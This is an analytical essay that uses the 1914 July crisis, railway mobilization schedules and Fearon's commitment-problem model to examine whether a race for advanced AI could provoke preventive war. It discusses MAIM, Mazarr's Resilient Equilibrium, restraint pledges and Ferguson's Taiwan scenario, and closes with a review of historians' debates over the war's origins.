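The leaders differed greatly in how much they knew, which helps to reconcile the two accounts. Sazonov may have misjudged partial mobilization, but by 30 July he had little doubt about what general mobilization would mean. Bethmann Hollweg knew that his army would march through Belgium but did not learn of the planned surprise attack on Liège until the end of July. Sir Edward Grey seems to have understood least. Trachtenberg is therefore convincing about the Russian decision, which mattered most, but less convincing about whether everyone knew how little time was left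 afterwards.

### The race to build lines

Timetables depend on track laid years earlier, and railway historians have looked for the railways' influence in that earlier construction. *The Great Train Race* (Mitchell 1992) finds that railways did not lead directly to war between France and Germany but accelerated the competition between them. *War by timetable?* (Stevenson 1999), which turns Taylor's title into a question, treats the building of strategic lines before 1914 as a race in its own right.

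German planners worried about the growth of Russia's railways. According to Norman Stone's history of the eastern front, Russia could send 250 trains a day towards its western border in 1910 and 360 in 1914, and planned for 560 by 1917. France was financing much of this. Around the end of 1913 it agreed to lend Russia up to 500 million francs a year for five years for railways, on condition that Russia built lines of military value and enlarged its army. The German plan assumed that Russia would be slow for about six weeks, and each new line made this less likely.

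Railways could therefore influence German decisions without anyone losing control. A minister could understand the timetables perfectly, have full authority over his generals, and still think that Germany's chances in a war were better in 1914 than they would be in 1917. The American historian Francis Gavin describes the same effect in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, where he asks whether the railways of 1914 offer any lessons about cyber weapons.

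### Three different claims

People who cite the railways of 1914 usually make one of three claims, and the evidence for each is quite different. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite, without endorsing, the interpretation that the railways contributed to both the outbreak and the scope of the war, which covers at least two of these claims.

Taylor's claim that railway schedules *caused* the war fails because the railways and the plans also existed during earlier crises that ended without a general war. Gavin lists Morocco in 1905–6 and 1911, Bosnia in 1908–9 and the Balkan Wars of 1912–13. During the Balkan Wars, Austria-Hungary and Russia kept extra troops under arms for months and then sent them home. Something else must have changed by 1914. The National Archives' *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* raises the possibility that alliances mattered more and that the railways were only a catalyst.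 Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, stresses Bethmann Hollweg's willingness to run a "calculated risk" by backing a local war in the Balkans that he knew might become continental. The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, thinks Germany preferred a continental war to a local one. If he is right, the order in which the armies mobilized hardly matters.

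The claim that schedules *shortened the time for diplomacy* is much easier to defend. Bethmann Hollweg's effort to restrain Vienna lasted a day and a half at most. On 31 July Grey offered to put pressure on France and Russia if Germany made a reasonable proposal, but Berlin had probably already heard of Russia's general mobilization. In his 2017 essay Trachtenberg calls this argument powerful and largely correct, but he adds that governments had shown very little interest in the terms of a settlement until the armies began to move and the danger of war made them start bargaining. If Russia had not mobilized at all, Bethmann Hollweg might never have sent the telegram that Russia's general mobilization then overtook.

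Politicians also used up time that the railway timetables allowed them. Almost four weeks passed between the murders in Sarajevo and the ultimatum to Serbia, and Vienna then demanded an answer within 48 hours. Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July, although Conrad had said his army could not invade until about 12 August, because Berchtold wanted to forestall mediation. No timetable required such an early declaration, and waiting two weeks would have left time for the bargaining that began on 29 July.

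The third claim, that schedules *widened* the war, rests largely on the scene with the Kaiser. By August 1914 Germany had no current plan for fighting Russia alone, so a quarrel in the Balkans led to an invasion of Belgium. Here too the choice came earlier, when Moltke dropped the eastern plan. France would probably have fought beside Russia in any case to avoid losing its ally. But without the attack through Liège, Britain would have had a much weaker reason to enter the war on 4 August, and its cabinet was badly divided until the last weekend. It might still have joined later to save France.

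### If AI shortens the time further

Each claim suggests a different worry about AI systems that speed up warning, planning or attack. If Taylor were right, the danger would be that a first order sets off all the others and leaders can't recover control. Weapons that return fire or break into networks without waiting for approval could create this danger, and keeping people in command would guard against it. But people took every important decision in 1914, so a promise to keep human control over nuclear weapons, like the one Biden and Xi made, would have changed nothing in St Petersburg on 30 July.

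The second claim is more troubling, because the alarm that makes governments bargain sets in faster than they can reach an agreement. Bethmann Hollweg had 33 hours, which was not enough. If AI cut the time needed to prepare a serious attack from days to an hour, governments would be just as frightened, but ministers would still need time to meet and persuade allies. AI might also save the defender time, for example by checking a doubtful warning. Schelling's remedy doesn't depend on which effect is larger, because a country whose forces can survive an attack doesn't need to respond within the hour, even if its rival can prepare an attack that quickly.

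Gavin's comparison of railways with cyber weapons is somewhat reassuring. He argues that both are mainly useful in combination with other forces. An army that can disable a radar network in seconds still needs days to move its tanks, so the time saved may matter little in a war of conquest, though it would matter much more before a missile strike.

On the third claim, AI might help. Moltke said his arrangements had taken a year of labor, and rerouting thousands of trains is the sort of problem that software can now solve quickly. Better planning tools could give a leader the limited options that the Kaiser lacked. But they would not remove steps like the seizure of Liège, which are worth taking only by surprise. Planners have a similar reason to use access to a rival's air-defense network in the first hours, because it can vanish as soon as an engineer repairs the flaw that allows it. Heads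 of government could ask in peacetime which of their alert measures involve entering someone else's territory or networks.

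## Preventive war and attacks on a rival's AI program

Russia's railway building gave German leaders a reason to prefer war in 1914 to war in 1917, even if Russia had no plan to attack them. Similarly, if one country seemed about to build an AI system that would make it far stronger than its rivals, those rivals might consider attacking while they still had a chance.

A coming shift in power doesn't explain a war by itself, because both sides would usually prefer some settlement to fighting, and a rising state has every reason to offer one while it is still weak. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree. The first is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength to get a better deal, so each may misjudge what the other would accept. The second is the commitment problem. The rising state can offer generous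 terms today, but it will want better terms once it is stronger, and under anarchy nobody can hold it to its promise.

### A war that both sides could have avoided

Suppose two states have one unit of revenue from a disputed territory to divide in each of ten periods. If they fight, the winner takes all the revenue from then on, and the war costs each side 0.1 units. One state is declining, and would win a war half the time in the first period but only a fifth of the time after that.

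If the declining state fights now, it expects to win half of the ten units, or 4.9 after subtracting the cost of war. If it waits, it can get at most the one unit available in the first period. After that, it can only threaten a war that would bring it a fifth of the remaining nine units, or 1.7 after the cost, and its rival has no reason to concede more. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.7, so the declining state attacks even if its rival offers to concede everything in the first period.

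Sharing every unit equally would have given each state 5 instead of 4.9. But from the second period onwards the rising state could get 7.1 by fighting and only 4.5 by continuing to share, so it would demand more, and the declining state can work this out at the start.

Changing the cost of war or the speed of the decline changes the result.

| Case | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer |
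|---|---|---|
| War costs 0.1 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| War costs 3 | 2 | 1 |
| War costs 5 | 0 | 1 |
| War costs 0.1, but the decline from a half to a fifth takes all ten periods, in equal steps | 4.9 | 5.1 |

Nuclear retaliation might raise the cost of war to 5. In this example, the declining state does better by keeping the peace once the cost exceeds 4. It is still badly off, because it can't credibly threaten to fight later and its rival can take everything from the second period on.

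In the last row, the declining state loses so little strength in any one period that its rival can compensate it by conceding about 0.8 of the first unit and slightly less of each later one. The speed of a shift matters as well as its size, because a fall from 50% to below about 44% would be enough to cause a war if it came in one step.

In Fearon's general version, the bargaining never ends and each period is worth δ times the one before. The rising state's chance of winning goes from p₁ to p₂, and war costs the declining state *c*. The declining state attacks if δp₂ − p₁ is greater than *c*(1 − δ)², assuming *c* is low enough for it to threaten war later. If δ is 0.9, *c* is 0.1 and the rising state's chance goes from 0.5 to 0.8, the left side is 0.22 and the right side is 0.001. As states care more about the future, δ approaches 1 and the right side shrinks towards zero, so patience makes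 preventive war more likely. Patience increases what the declining state stands to lose here, whereas it can help states cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Fear of the peace to come

The declining state in this model fears having to accept a worse peace later, rather than being attacked. Fearon illustrates this with the war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it a great deal of leverage over Americans, whatever Saddam Hussein intended in 1990.

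The two states in Fearon's model understand each other's motives perfectly, so showing peaceful intentions doesn't help them, though it can end a security dilemma. To avoid a preventive war, the rising state would have to give up part of its new strength. Fearon thinks European governments sometimes did this through "compensation", in which a state that had gained territory let its rivals gain some too. But he thinks a Russian promise in 1914 to stay restrained in the Balkans would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making.

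In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. They think it is especially plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to dominate the others. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The post calls such a war preemptive, but it would be preventive.

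Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, and complete dominance over other states may look like such a prize. But Powell (2006) argued that these cases are really commitment problems too. Two states could draw lots for the prize, which would give each the same chance of winning as a war would, without the destruction. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

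### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of preventive attack could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI at the time. They expect states to sabotage any rival that bids for complete dominance through AI, and if every state knows this, none should try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and they think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

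They argue that a project to build superintelligence threatens other states whether its owner keeps control of the system or loses it. This threat could outweigh even the fear of nuclear retaliation. In the example, a cost of 5 was enough to prevent war because the worst outcome of peace was getting nothing. Suppose domination is worse than that and costs the dominated state 0.5 in every period. Fighting now would be worth −2.5. Peace would be worth −3.5, even if the state got the whole first unit before nine periods of domination, so attacking would again be the better choice.

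A state can only stop a rival's AI project if it can find it. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying on AI developers is easy, and that at most companies an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the messaging program, would be enough to get in. They also propose using the threat of sabotage to press rivals to accept inspections. One day, AI inspectors might examine a developer's code on site and report only whether it complied with an agreement.

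Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, thinks this is too optimistic. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. The 2003 invasion of Iraq gives some support to this worry. The American government had watched Iraq closely for more than a decade and still went to war over weapons stockpiles that did not exist.

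Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that their plan starts with spying and covert sabotage, so the first mistake might ruin a training run without killing anyone. But they still need a line between acceptable and dangerous projects. The clearest candidate in their paper is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Outsiders would struggle to tell a laboratory where AI does most of the research from one where it does all of it.

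Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating attacks on a rival's AI project. Spies steal information, then insiders or hackers covertly corrupt the training of a model. Next come open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. They note that training results are hard to predict even without interference, so a developer might not notice the sabotage. They also think a state couldn't protect its project by building the data center underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished.

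Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal, a state would need to disable only the most dangerous project, which might be much easier. But past attacks on weapons programs suggest that such attacks tend to delay programs rather than end them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret program to enrich uranium. The Stuxnet worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a model, broke about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. AI developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they could recover quickly from an attack they noticed. Errors that went unnoticed for months would do more damage.

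To keep threats against a rival's AI program from starting a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a larger conflict. They also want both sides to build large data centers far from cities and show restraint in fortifying them. They cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in it to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles.

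Mazarr argues that this comparison gets nuclear deterrence backwards. The superpowers were fairly safe because neither could expect to disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first at the other's AI. He fears that governments would watch each other with near paranoia and might start a war over ambiguous evidence. He also notes that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then block any attack, so the threat gives every state a reason to speed up its AI program and hide it.

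Hendrycks and colleagues point out that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. American officials asked whether the Soviet Union would cooperate, but it wasn't interested. The United States decided not to act alone, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The case supports the claim that a coming shift in power makes governments think about attacking. China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons, as it can now, so the case also suggests that governments may hold back even without that threat.

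In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If they are right, a plan that depends on trust will fail, and critics who reject MAIM still need some other way to stop a frightened government from attacking. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the danger would disappear if nobody talked about sabotage, but it does not make the threat of sabotage more reliable. The lower rungs of the ladder are credible because they are cheap and deniable, but they would probably only delay a project. The upper rungs could do much more damage, but using them against a nuclear power might start a war, which the attacker would want even less than losing the AI race.

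### How sudden would the shift be?

Much of this dispute is about how fast AI could advance. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer making 10,000 copies of an AI system that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps". He thinks it will be far ahead in some fields and much less useful in others, such as biology and strategic decision-making, where causes are complex and chance plays a large part. Even a brilliant design for a weapon or a drug would need testing and manufacturing, which could take years. This resembles the case in the last row of the table, where decline was gradual and a bargain was possible at every step.

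If Mazarr is right about the pace, preventive war is much less likely. But he accepts that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, and a government may not know which kind of shift it faces until late. In the example, a leader who wrongly expected the chance of winning to fall from 50% to 20% in one step would attack just as readily as one who was right.

Mazarr proposes an alternative strategy, Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while improving their intelligence about those programs and trying not to fall far behind. Above all, each would hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and prepare its society to keep working through cyberattacks and other AI-related disasters. Hendrycks and colleagues give the opposite advice on hardening. A laboratory that is easy to attack may tempt a frightened rival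 to strike, but if its government fortifies it heavily, rivals may conclude that the government is preparing to race for dominance. The second danger is probably greatest when the fortified site is one giant secret project, and smaller when a country spreads ordinary computing over many places.

### Three ways to prevent an attack

RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak think preventive war over AI is unlikely, as they argued in a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". Burdette and Hiwot Demelash also wrote a RAND working paper that year on the risks of preventive attack in the AI race.

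Mueller's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues explains why a motive for war is not enough to cause one. AI would first have to make leaders more interested in using force, for example through fear or overconfidence. Deterrence would then have to fail, meaning that leaders thought an attack was worth the risk. Mueller notes that interstate wars are rare even though hostility between states is common. He also thinks China might prefer to let Americans do the expensive pioneering work and then copy it. With that plan, China would gain more from stealing American research than from wrecking it.

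Because leaders act on what they believe about AGI, even a state without a decisive capability could face an attack. Mueller groups the ways to prevent such an attack into three approaches.

The first, "protect and preempt", makes an attack less likely to succeed. A government can intercept missiles, conceal important sites, build spare capacity or, at the extreme, attack the rival's weapons first. Most of these measures cost money immediately, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. They also do little to deter a very cheap attack. If success is worth 100 to the attacker and an attempt costs 1, even a 2% chance makes the attempt worthwhile.

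"Threaten and respond" means deterring an attack by threatening retaliation that would outweigh the attacker's gains. Nuclear arsenals already deter large attacks, but a threat to answer the loss of a data center with nuclear weapons is hard to believe. Retaliating only against the attacker's own AI may not deter it either. Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would gladly give up a rook for the opponent's queen. Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. Everyone would know who had launched a missile strike, but investigators might never prove who was behind an engineer's sudden death or a corrupted training run.

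Mueller's third approach, "reassure and reward", aims to make not attacking more acceptable to the rival. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought their position would only get worse, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they were about to lose the AI race decisively. To reassure a rival, a government could share some of the technology, let outsiders observe its projects, or even leave its own AI infrastructure open to attack, though this last option conflicts with fully protecting its data centers.

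Some measures avoid this conflict. A government that gets better at tracing cyberattacks makes retaliation more credible without threatening anyone who doesn't intend to attack. The same is largely true of spare computing capacity, though companies may not want to pay for idle computers.

### Promising not to use an advantage

Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states cannot trust each other leaves out the possibility of a government working to earn trust. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explores how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made this easy. The paper calls such a threat "trampling".

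They concede that the hardest case is very hard, for two reasons. First, AI might change the balance of power so much that present costs no longer matter. A president could publicly swear to respect other countries' sovereignty, and breaking the oath would damage America's reputation, but a state that could dominate the world might not care much about its reputation. An aggressive government would therefore make the same promise as a peaceful one, then wait. Second, governments change. A rival can learn little from an honest promise about what the next president would do, or about how the present one would behave with far more power than any leader has had.

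Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make trampling difficult or impossible, even if a later government wanted to do it. Developers might write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behavior, or use hardware that prevents it from acquiring certain abilities. Some of their ideas depend on technology that does not exist yet. A rival would also need a way to check that the model in use was the one it had inspected, and that nobody had retrained it.

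Their argument is more persuasive when rivals are uncertain. A rival may doubt that AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to trample others. Suppose the decline in the ten-period example is only a possibility, and the balance otherwise stays even. If war costs 0.1, attacking is worthwhile only if the probability of decline is above about 19%. A rival that gives each of the three propositions a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, puts the overall danger at 12.5% and can accept a deal. At 60% each, it puts the danger at about 22% and attacks. A promise could therefore lower the perceived danger enough to prevent an attack, even if no rival fully believes it.

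Patell and Guest argue that such promises would protect the United States, though some Americans may see them as a concession to an adversary, because even a war the country was likely to win would be extremely damaging. They note that at times during the Cold War the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

A promise by the government might not be enough, because much of the relevant work happens in private companies. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The analysts treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind was a London company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

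Patell and Guest note that estimates of the danger differ enormously, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Neither estimate can rest on a record of similar cases, because nobody has ever faced this situation.

### Would China move on Taiwan first?

Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that if China feared losing the AI race, it might move against Taiwan rather than attack a data center. His argument starts from Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found thousands of flaws in widely used software. He writes that for at least six months the United States would have such a model and China would not, and he compares this with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

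Ferguson thinks the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, could reasonably fear an American cyberattack, and that the risk grows the longer China waits. China's most obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the most advanced chips. Drawing on the researcher Eyck Freymann, Ferguson suggests that China might not need to invade, and could instead claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. The United States would then have to decide whether to fight over them, after its war with Iran had used up much of its stock of some weapons.

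Even a short lead can be dangerous, as a change to the ten-period example shows. Anthropic expects others to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 18 months, but China may not be safe if it simply waits. Suppose the weaker state's chance of winning falls to a fifth in the second period and returns to a half in the third. In the second period the leader can get 7.1 by fighting but at most 5.1 from peace, because its advantage is about to disappear. It would therefore attack, and the weaker state, foreseeing this, will attack in the first period. Mueller, citing Burdette and Demelash, similarly warns that a state which already has AGI might attack to keep its lead.

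This reasoning assumes that fighting does little damage and that the winner keeps what it wins. A cyberattack that shut down Chinese networks for a few weeks would not give the United States control of China, and China could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If war reduced each state's payoff by 5, the leader would get 2.2 by fighting in the second period. It would get 5 from peace if it took that period's unit and the two states split the rest equally.

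Ferguson also has little direct evidence of what Xi thinks. He relies partly on what he calls the paranoid psychology of Marxist-Leninist leaders. He cites an article in which China's security minister, Chen Yixin, called for special protection of "national strategic assets", which sounds more like defense than preparation for an attack. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage.

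The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 is also a mixed precedent. The Soviet Union did not go to war, but in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin. The blockade left the other side to decide whether to shoot first, as a Chinese claim to customs control over Taiwan would. The United States and its allies supplied the city by air, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. This suggests that a weaker power may take serious risks without wanting a war, and that the stronger one may find a response short of fighting. A blockade of Taiwan's chip exports would be much harder to defeat with an airlift, since China could shoot down cargo planes close to its own coast.

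Ferguson wants the two countries to negotiate an AI arms control agreement now. The Soviet Union did not feel ready to discuss limits until it had caught up in nuclear forces, but he thinks China needs an agreement because it is behind. If Fearon is right, the agreement would have to limit the shift in power itself, since the weaker state can't rely on promises about how the stronger one will behave later. Anthropic wants American policy to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. A modern form of compensation would be to let China buy enough advanced chips to stay within reach. This would weaken China's reason to move against Taiwan, but it would also help a rival that might not keep an agreement once it has caught up.

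## Was the First World War inevitable? What historians dispute

Writers cite 1914 as evidence for preventive war, the danger of rigid schedules and the security dilemma, and each use depends on an explanation of why the war happened. Historians have argued about that for more than a century, partly because they have been answering different questions: whether Europe was likely to have a great war sooner or later, whether war was likely in the summer of 1914 in particular, whether any government wanted it, and which government was most responsible.

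Suppose Europe had one serious crisis a year, each with a 10% chance of ending in general war. Each crisis would probably end peacefully, but the chance of at least one general war would be 65% over ten years and 88% over twenty. A historian who calls the war of 1914 improbable and a political scientist who calls a European war likely could therefore both be right. Blame is a separate question, since a government can be mainly responsible for starting a war that was likely anyway.

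### Nations that slid into war

By the 1930s most writers blamed impersonal forces. David Lloyd George, Britain's prime minister for the last two years of the war, wrote that Europe had "slithered over the brink". This view suited governments that wanted better relations with Germany, because the Treaty of Versailles had held Germany and its allies responsible for all the war's damage.

Politics also shaped the evidence, as *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (Mulligan, 2016) explains. The German Foreign Office set up a section to attack the "war guilt" clause and published more than 40 volumes of diplomatic documents. The editors left out some of the Kaiser's more revealing comments and falsified other papers. Both the German series and its French counterpart began with documents from the 1870s. Mulligan argues that this drew historians away from July 1914 and towards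 the flaws of the international order. The documents also came from foreign ministries, so they revealed less about what the generals had wanted.

Some, including the French historian Pierre Renouvin, rejected the new view and still held Germany and Austria-Hungary mainly responsible. But in the early 1950s a commission of French and German historians, Renouvin among them, recommended that school textbooks adopt the interwar interpretation.

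Herz, Butterfield and Waltz all wrote in the 1950s, when the accepted account of 1914 was that no government was to blame. Their arguments don't depend on one war, but governments with reasons to prefer that account had some influence on the histories that seemed to confirm those arguments.

### Fischer and the meeting of December 1912

Fritz Fischer, a historian in Hamburg, ended that consensus with *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961), published in English as *Germany's Aims in the First World War*. One of his main documents was a list of war aims that Bethmann Hollweg's office drew up in September 1914. It included taking iron ore fields from France, turning Belgium into a vassal state and putting central Europe's economy under German leadership. Fischer thought these aims continued prewar German policy. In *War of Illusions* (1969) he went further and argued that German leaders had been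 planning a war since the end of 1912.

His evidence for the date was a meeting on 8 December 1912, which historians call the "war council". The Kaiser had just learned that Britain would probably not stand aside if Germany attacked France, and summoned his senior generals and admirals. According to the diary of Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller, who was there, Moltke called war unavoidable and said the sooner it came, the better. Admiral Tirpitz wanted to wait 18 months, until the navy could move its largest ships through the enlarged Kiel Canal, which opened in June 1914.

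The coincidence is striking, but nobody in Berlin arranged the murders in Sarajevo. Bethmann Hollweg was not at the meeting, and Müller thought it had achieved almost nothing. Two months after the meeting, Moltke advised Conrad against attacking Serbia. The meeting is good evidence that leading officers wanted a war at a favorable moment, but much weaker evidence that the government had chosen a date.

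Fischer's fiercest critic was Gerhard Ritter, who had fought in the war. Ritter accepted that German generals had too much influence, but he thought Germany's leaders were reacting to encirclement by hostile powers. Fischer answered that Germany had encircled itself by making threats over Morocco and the Balkans. He attributed those threats to the ruling elites' fear of constitutional reform at home.

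If Fischer is right, different men in Berlin might have kept the peace, so the railway example in the 2019 essay is badly chosen and closer to a case of misuse. But Fischer also thought that Germany's political system pushed its leaders towards risky policies, which places his explanation in Waltz's second image.

By the 1980s few historians accepted that Germany had planned the war well in advance, but most agreed that it was more responsible than any other great power. Fischer had never claimed that Germany was solely responsible.

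### Schroeder and the collapsing bridge

The American historian Paul Schroeder thought both sides were asking the wrong question. His 1972 article "World War I as Galloping Gertie" takes its title from the nickname of a suspension bridge in Washington State that twisted apart in the wind in 1940. An engineer studying the collapse would ask why the bridge couldn't withstand the wind, not which gust destroyed it. Schroeder similarly argued that great powers had always had plenty of reasons to fight, so historians should ask what had kept the peace in the 19th century and why it no longer did.

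After Napoleon's defeat, the great powers usually treated each other's survival as a common interest and managed crises together. By 1914 they were competing for gains, and each expected the others to look after themselves. Austria-Hungary suffered most. Nearly everyone expected trouble if it collapsed, but Britain, France and Russia were busy containing Germany, and no government took responsibility for preserving the empire. In Schroeder's view, Austria-Hungary finally acted out of desperation.

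He returned to the subject in a chapter for Goertz and Levy (2005), *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, where he asked what leaders would have had to do to preserve peace and concluded that doing all of it would have been almost impossible.

Schroeder's explanation is structural, but it falls outside Waltz's definition because it rests on a change in the rules by which governments treated each other. If he is right, the case supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's hope that norms can make a dangerous situation safer. It also suggests, less hopefully, that a single government can do little once the others have abandoned the norms.

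The main difficulty for Schroeder's argument is that the great powers managed a Balkan crisis together as late as 1912–13. His defenders can reply that the powers did so at Austria-Hungary's expense, since Serbia nearly doubled its territory in those two years.

### Clark and his critics

The historian Christopher Clark reopened the argument about responsibility with *The Sleepwalkers* (2012). He asked how the war came about instead of who was guilty, and described the crisis as a tragedy with no single culprit, the product of a political culture that all the governments shared. He gave Serbia much more attention than earlier writers had. Dragutin Dimitrijević, one of the officers who murdered the Serbian king and queen in 1903, later helped plan the attack in Sarajevo. Clark was also harder on France and Russia than most historians had been.

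The book had sold about 200,000 copies in German by April 2014. In a survey that January, 58% of Germans blamed every country that had taken part, and only 19% thought Germany was mainly responsible.

In *Guilt or Responsibility?*, Mombauer (2015) accepts that Clark found warmongers in every capital, but she points out that he leaves out much of the evidence of German scheming before the war, which makes Germany look better than it should. She also gives more weight to Austria-Hungary's first moves. It ordered preparations for its Danube warships on 21 July, two days before delivering the ultimatum, and attacked Belgrade while other governments were still proposing mediation.

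Gerd Krumeich, a German historian, thinks Germany bore the greatest responsibility because it used the crisis to test whether Russia was ready to fight. Volker Berghahn thinks historians need not search every European capital for those responsible, since Berlin and Vienna remain the best places to look. Sean McMeekin instead blames Russia, which he thinks wanted control of the Turkish Straits. Most other historians disagree with him, including Keith Neilson, who objected that preparing to defend oneself is not the same as attacking first.

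These historians agree more than the tone of their debate suggests. Mulligan finds that Clark and Thomas Otte, whose *July Crisis* (2014) is much more critical of Vienna and Berlin, both think no single country deserves most of the blame, and both describe decisions that had unintended results. Mombauer reports a broad consensus that the war was not inevitable and that individuals' choices caused it, rather than alliances or arms races. Herwig, in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?* (2011), similarly concludes that small groups of men in each capital deliberately chose war.

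This consensus is evidence against the view that structure *determined* the outcome, which Taylor held when he blamed the timetables. It is weaker evidence against the 2019 essay, which is about the level of risk. A war with a 60% chance of happening is not inevitable, and people still have to choose it. The shared political culture that Clark describes is itself part of the situation, and would have influenced whoever held office.

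### What each government preferred

To judge how much the situation constrained people in 1914, the American political scientist Jack Levy examined the options they had in "Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914" (1990/91). A version of his analysis appears in the book he edited with Gary Goertz. He distinguished four possible outcomes: a negotiated peace in which Serbia made large concessions, a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, a continental war that drew in Russia, Germany and France, and a world war that also drew in Britain. He then worked out how each government ranked them.

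| Government | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary | Local war | World war |
| Germany | Local war | World war |
| Russia | Negotiated peace | Local war |
| Serbia | Negotiated peace | Local war |
| France | Negotiated peace | Continental war without Britain |
| Britain | Negotiated peace | Continental war without Britain |

No government considered a world war the best outcome, and the two that did most to start the fighting, Austria-Hungary and Germany, considered it the worst. It could still happen because those two preferred a local war to a negotiated peace, while Russia preferred a larger war to watching Austria-Hungary crush Serbia. France had to stand by Russia or lose its ally, and Britain ultimately preferred fighting to a German victory over France.

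If Berlin and Vienna had been certain of all this, they would have expected an attack on Serbia to lead to the outcome they most feared. Levy therefore argues that Germany backed Austria-Hungary only because it believed Britain would stay out. An example with invented numbers shows why that belief mattered. Suppose German leaders valued a negotiated peace at 1, a local war at 3, a continental war at 2 and a world war at −10. If they thought Russia had an even chance of staying out, backing Austria-Hungary was the better choice only if they put the chance of Britain joining a continental war below 25%. If they were sure Russia would fight, that threshold falls to about 8%.

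Britain could hardly have told them the true figure, because its cabinet was divided and British preferences became clear only at the end of the crisis. Banks in London wanted neutrality because a war would damage trade with Germany, and Levy thinks this made it harder for Grey to threaten Germany openly. Close economic ties, which many people expect to prevent wars, may have made this one more likely.

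Levy also looked at the alternatives that leaders rejected. At the start of July, Germany urged Austria-Hungary to strike quickly, while Europe was still shocked by the murders. But the Hungarian prime minister, Stephen Tisza, opposed war, and Emperor Franz Joseph wanted to wait for proof that Serbia was involved. On 26 July Grey proposed a conference, and Germany refused.

On 28 July the Kaiser read Serbia's conciliatory reply and decided there was no longer any reason for war. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade as a guarantee and then stop. That evening, after Austria-Hungary had declared war, Bethmann Hollweg passed on a version of the idea. He left out the Kaiser's view that war was now unnecessary, and he told his ambassador not to give the impression that Germany wanted to hold its ally back.

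The next day Grey warned the German ambassador that Britain might not be able to stand aside. Many historians think this warning, more than Russia's partial mobilization, explains the telegrams in which Bethmann Hollweg urged Vienna to negotiate. If so, an earlier warning might have stopped him before Austria-Hungary committed itself, but it might also have encouraged Russia and France to take more risks.

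Levy concluded that writers had exaggerated both the story of an accidental war and the story of a German drive for world power. In a later summary of the article, he wrote that war was already likely when the archduke died, and that leaders had a little room to maneuver, which shrank as the crisis went on. He treated bad crisis management as a secondary cause.

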